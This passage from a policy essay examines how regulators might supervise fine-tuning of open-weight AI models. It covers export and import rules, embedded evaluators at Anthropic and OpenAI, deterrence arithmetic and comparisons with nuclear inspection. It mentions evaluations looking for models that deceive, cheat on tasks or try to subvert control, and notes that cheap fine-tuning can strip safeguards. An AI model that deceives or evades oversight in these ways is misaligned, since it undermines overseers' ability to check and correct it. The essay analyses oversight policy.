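Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it sells access to closed models and free ones compete with it. It has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek distil its models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that the government should be able to block a frontier model if third-party assessment finds unacceptable risks. In the passages Rozenshtein quotes, Amodei would judge a model by the danger it presents, and he also asks for protection against political favouritism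 and arbitrary decisions. The government could use such a power to stop an American developer from releasing a model, but it could only ban the use or distribution of a Chinese open model within the United States.

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* opposes restrictions on open models and asks whether limiting access to one supplier controls an ability or only determines who can use it easily. The market's response to the June order gives some support to the second possibility. Graylin and Rosenwasser recount that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as free of borders, and that a Japanese company advertised a model as being without "the risk of export controls". They see these as responses to American policy. Models take longer than a day to train, so the order can have influenced only the timing and the advertising. Still, foreign customers had just seen a service disappear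 without notice, which gave them a good reason to want weights they could keep.

MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, proposes mandatory safety testing for all models, whatever their country of origin. Testing is a better guide to a model's danger than nationality is, and a derivative made in California from a Chinese model could be tested like any other. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models.

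The available legal tools differ in how much they could do. The Entity List restricts what Americans supply to a company, but doesn't stop them from downloading what it publishes. BIS put Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, on the list in January 2025, and Zhipu later released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 worldwide. Sanctions would go further by forbidding most dealings with a company, but the law behind them protects "informational materials", which might include model weights. A third possibility is the 2019 executive order on foreign technology that threatens national security. The Harvard Law Review considers it a poor basis for the order against Anthropic because it was designed for imports. For the same reason, it fits Chinese models better. The government has used it to ban sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company.

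An import ban could make American hubs remove Chinese models and stop American hosts from fine-tuning them. Law-abiding companies would switch to other models, but a modifier with bad intentions could download the same weights from ModelScope and would no longer have any reason to use an American host that checks its customers. A US supervisor would therefore see much less of how people modify the most widely used open models.

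Uren reports that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. These restrictions could keep future Chinese models from foreign modifiers more effectively than any American rule, because they would apply before publication. But foreign supervisors would have no say in which models Beijing held back.

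## Who would supervise, and why anyone would submit

Whichever of these mechanisms a government chose, an organisation would have to run it, and most of the people being supervised would have to cooperate. No organisation does this job today. The nearest equivalents work inside large AI developers that invited them, which is much easier than supervising strangers who have downloaded a model.

### Five candidates

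| Candidate | Source of authority | Funding | Access to modifiers' work | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Statute, or voluntary agreements if it has no powers | Taxes | Whatever the law allows | The same government may want a strong AI industry |
| Licensed private auditor | State licence and a contract | Fees, usually from the client | What the client agrees to show | Wants the client to hire it again |
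| Non-profit evaluator | Reputation and agreements | Donations and grants | By invitation | Depends on access that the company can end |
| Model hub | Control of its own site | Customers and investors | Everything published there, nothing private | Wants more uploads and users |
| International agency | Treaty | Member states | What the treaty and the host country allow | Powerful members may protect their own companies |

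Only a body with legal authority can force someone it has no agreement with to open their records. The EU's AI Office has such powers, but only over providers. The number of private auditors could grow with the amount of work, but a public institute with a few dozen staff would soon fall behind.

Private audits are less reliable because the client usually chooses and pays the auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely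 to report a reading as within the limit when it was over, and the factories cut their pollution. A regulator could copy this for fine-tuning by charging hosts and compute providers a levy and assigning the auditors itself.

Any supervisor would also have to protect what it learns. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed two of its own security incidents. In March attackers stole a key to its account for running public models and used up a lot of its credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data, but failed. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but considers both incidents near-misses. A supervisor that held the training records of thousands of companies, or the keys to encrypted models, would attract far more effort from attackers.

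### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the six have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

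On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The report explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but have to trust METR's reading of it.

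Redactions aren't always this heavy. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Inside access also produces findings that outsiders would miss. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

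One of Anthropic's criteria for independence is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compared this with accounting, where auditors would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

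Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes. This is harder to fix than the social ties. Unlike a bank with a government supervisor, an AI company can dismiss its supervisor until a law says otherwise.

### OpenAI's four assessors

A month later OpenAI began a similar programme. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors.

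The non-profit laboratory Transluce published detailed terms for its work with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under these terms, Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to review how OpenAI tests its models for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

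Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can request redactions of non-public information. Under the agreement, Transluce also may not publish results about unreleased models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version and can hear complaints about access or redactions. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Any supervisor could usefully publish such a record, since it takes little effort and makes refusals visible.

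Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that OpenAI's models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. By 4 December Apollo was complaining about the terms. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

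OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Even Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, which is also why OpenAI could set the terms.

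### Supervising people who never invited anyone

These evaluators are examining a known company that has offices, records and employees and wants the public to believe its safety claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) builds on this by having evaluators try to confirm or disprove a developer's claims. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model has usually made no such claims, and the supervisor has to find out that the fine-tuned version exists and who made it before evaluating it.

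The work per subject is also very different. Six people working for four months spent two person-years on a limited question at one company. At that rate, examining 1,000 commercial modifiers a year would take a staff of 2,000. Most modifiers would need far less attention, but a supervisor would still have to rely on automatic tests and save its experts for the few cases that looked serious.

Embedded evaluators could still help supervise fine-tuning at two points. Before a developer publishes a model's weights, they could check whether the developer has fine-tuned the model as a hostile modifier would and reported the results honestly. At a company that sells fine-tuning, they could examine the datasets and fine-tuned models that pass the company's filters. In both cases, the company would have to agree to let them in.

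### What each party wants

A company that sells a fine-tuned model is the easiest modifier to supervise because it has customers, an address and money to lose. A test that finds weakened safeguards may also save it from an expensive accident. It will mostly worry about delay, cost and leaks to competitors.

For a hobbyist, the paperwork can be a bigger burden than the project. If a fine-tuning run costs $120 and the forms take ten hours, many people will give up or ignore the rule. An automatic test when they upload the model would take almost none of their time.

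The developer of the original model wants people to build on it, because derivatives attract users and advertise the company. It would benefit from hearing about flaws that appear after fine-tuning. But a developer that knows about a dangerous derivative may face pressure to intervene when it often has no way to do so, and some developers may prefer not to know for that reason.

Like fine-tuning hosts, compute providers and hubs have more reason to support a rule that binds all of them than to be strict alone. A hub must also consider users who upload uncensored models for legitimate reasons and would resent having them taken down.

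A malicious modifier has nothing to gain from honest supervision but might still apply for it. They could submit a harmless derivative, obtain a certificate, and show it to customers who are using a different model. A certificate is therefore worth little without proof that the answers customers receive come from the certified model.

### Making supervision worth accepting

More modifiers would submit to supervision if they got something in return. Gomes suggests offering chip makers market access through fewer export restrictions on chips that contain certified safety features. Similarly, public hospitals, for example, could buy fine-tuned models only from suppliers that had passed an independent test. Private customers could make the same demand without waiting for a law.

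Insurers could offer lower premiums to companies that accept audits. If a company pays $100,000 a year for liability cover and an audit costs $15,000, a 20% discount would more than pay for the audit. The insurer could also lose money if the audit was poor, so it would have a reason to insist on a good one. Underwriters Laboratories is a good precedent. It began testing electrical products in the 1890s with money from fire insurers, and many American shops and building inspectors came to expect its mark. Unlike those fire insurers, insurers of fine-tuned models have few reliable records of past losses, and they would probably exclude the largest disasters from cover.

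A law could also limit the damages a modifier owes if its derivative has passed an independent test. Gomes cites a 2025 proposal by Wong at the R Street Institute to shield developers of lower-risk open models from much of their liability for misuse by others. Limiting damages for tested derivatives would reward testing, but if the test were easy, it would also protect careless companies from paying full damages to the people they harmed.

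Registered modifiers could also receive warnings. Tse and colleagues observe that a fix to an open model works only if each downstream developer chooses to adopt it. A supervisor with a list of derivatives and contact details could quickly alert the affected companies, which might be reason enough for a hospital to register.

### A deterrence calculation

Penalties have to deal with those whom benefits don't attract. In the simplest model, a modifier complies when

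p × F > G,

where p is the chance of a penalty, F is its size and G is what the modifier gains by not complying. Suppose a company would save $20,000 by skipping a required test, and the fine is $500,000. It should comply if p is above 4%.

But p is the product of three probabilities, because the supervisor has to learn of the derivative, identify who made it, and then win a case. If those probabilities are 30%, 50% and 40%, p is 6%. The expected fine is then $30,000, and the company takes the test.

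If someone fine-tunes a model privately and lives in another country, the supervisor might have a 2% chance of learning about it, a 20% chance of identifying the person and a 25% chance of getting a foreign court to act. That makes p 0.1% and the expected fine $500. To deter the same gain of $20,000, the fine would have to exceed $20 million, which hardly any individual could pay. Criminologists have generally found that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the severity of the punishment, so a bigger fine is a poor substitute for detection.

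Mistakes weaken deterrence too. If a company that takes the test still has a chance q of a wrongful penalty, obeying the rule lowers its risk only from p to q, and the condition becomes

(p − q) × F > G.

With p at 6% and q at 3%, obeying the rule is worth only $15,000 to the company in the example, so skipping the test becomes the better choice. A supervisor that often accuses honest modifiers therefore gives them less reason to obey the rule.

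### Why 90% coverage can miss nearly everyone who matters

Suppose modifiers carry out 100 dangerous fine-tuning runs a year, and a supervisor can see 90% of the places where people train. If these modifiers chose places at random, the supervisor would see about 90 of their runs. But if the modifiers behind 95 of the runs looked for unsupervised places and found them, the supervisor would see only about 90% of the remaining five, or about 4.5% of all dangerous runs.

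The supervisor would still see 89.9% of all runs, hardly fewer than before, and could truthfully report that it covered nearly all fine-tuning. Someone modifying a model can choose an unsupervised server. Airport security avoids this problem because passengers can't choose a gate without a scanner.

A better measure is the cost of avoiding supervision. Computing for the 70-billion-parameter run costs about $120. If an unsupervised provider charged three times as much, avoiding supervision would cost an extra $240, which wouldn't stop anyone serious.

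The figures are more encouraging for the largest models. GLM-5.3 needs at least 24 H100s just to hold its full weights. At $30,000 each, a modifier who had to buy them would pay $720,000 before anything else. But if just one unsupervised company rented out the same chips at $4 an hour, two days would cost about $4,600. Extending supervision to the last few providers could therefore matter more than all the coverage before it, at least for models this large. (A compressed copy would need fewer chips, so these figures are an upper estimate.)

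### The displacement argument

Supervision might even reduce what the authorities can see. Gomes argues that when governments restrict access to open models without offering a supervised alternative, people turn to informal channels, foreign cloud companies and providers outside Western regulation. Auditors then lose access to activity they could have checked.

Gomes's evidence includes the smuggling of Nvidia chips after the United States restricted exports and the spread of programs that run compressed models on home computers. It also includes a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees at their organisations were using prohibited AI tools.

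This evidence shows that people get round restrictions, but not that restrictions increased unseen activity, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. The Gartner survey is about employees who use public chatbots at work, which is very different from fine-tuning. Home computers would have become able to run small models whatever governments did.

Whether displacement outweighs deterrence depends on how many people give up. Suppose 100 people each do one dangerous run a year, and the authorities can see 60 of those runs. A new restriction persuades 30 people to stop, but only a fifth of the other 70 stay visible, so the number of unseen runs rises from 40 to 56. If the restriction instead persuaded 60 people to stop, with the same fraction of the rest staying visible, unseen runs would fall to 32. For fine-tuning, nobody has measured how many people a restriction would stop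 or how many of the rest would stay visible.

Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks in some cases, and expects fewer people to avoid oversight if they have a good supervised option, such as monitored cloud services with subsidised access. This seems right for universities and small companies in poorer countries, which often can't afford suitable chips. Cheap supervised computing would give them a reason to accept checks they could otherwise avoid, but it wouldn't attract people whose aims the checks are meant to stop.

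Gomes defends controls built into chips by arguing that door locks make burglary harder, even though they don't prevent all of it. The same argument applies to the restrictions Gomes criticises. Extra cost and delay deter casual offenders and give investigators more payments and messages to find.

Door locks protect one house at a time, though, and one published derivative can supply everybody. Suppose 20 skilled groups would each have a 90% chance of making and publishing a certain dangerous derivative this year. If supervision cuts each group's chance to 10%, the chance that at least one succeeds is still

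1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Supervision would have to cut each group's chance to about 2% to bring the total down to a third. Until it does, its main benefit is that the derivative is likely to appear later.

### The comparison with nuclear inspections

People who want an international supervisor for AI often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors rely on a kind of bookkeeping. For each site and period, they calculate

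material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If the result is larger than measurement errors can explain, some material may be missing. Seals and cameras help inspectors notice if anyone moves material between visits. In many countries, inspectors can also take environmental samples by wiping surfaces for particles that may reveal undeclared work long after it ended.

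None of this works for model weights, because people can copy them without reducing the original stock. Fine-tuning also leaves no physical residue, so if the modifier deletes the logs and keeps the modified model private, an inspector who arrives a month later may find what looks like an ordinary server.

Chips are a better counterpart to uranium. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that computing hardware is easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms because it is physical. The paper examines how countries could check each other's compliance with agreements on AI, and concludes that rules about the computations in data centres cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. One scheme would put special-purpose verification devices in data centres and process the sensitive records in a separate data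 centre that both sides had checked.

Harack and colleagues deliberately choose assumptions that make the problem harder. They assume, for example, that developers will learn to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so an agreement would have to cover small sites as well as large ones. They also assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, so a country would have to prove that it was following the rules without revealing what it was computing. They regard this as the central political difficulty for some agreements.

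That makes their conclusion more impressive, but it concerns governments that have agreed to inspections and large amounts of computing. Inspectors could apply the nuclear formula to chip-hours by comparing the hours available in a data centre with the hours its owner has declared. A site with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If the accounts are accurate to 0.1%, 87,600 chip-hours remain unexplained. On H100s, that is enough for about 3,000 of the 70-billion-parameter fine-tuning runs, or some 300 million of the one-second runs that can remove safeguards.

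Nuclear inspectors have a milder version of this problem. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with an accounting error of 0.1% can't account for 8 kilograms, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors can't rely on bookkeeping alone at such plants, but only a few exist, whereas any room with a suitable server could be a fine-tuning site.

Gomes proposes that an AI agency check the total training computation, the type and size of each model, whether the developer has completed safety tests, and any declared limits on use. The agency would look more closely after unusual computing patterns, missed reports, very large training runs or credible tips about violations. Of these triggers, only tips seem likely to help with small fine-tuning runs. Gomes acknowledges that software, unlike nuclear material, is easy to copy, and intends the nuclear comparison to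 apply to the institutions rather than the technology.

The institutions have limits too. The IAEA can't punish a country, but its board can report violations to the UN Security Council, whose members decide what to do. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the main nuclear treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The expulsion at least warned other governments that something was wrong. Nobody would get such a warning about a person fine-tuning a model at home, because no inspectors would be there in the first place.
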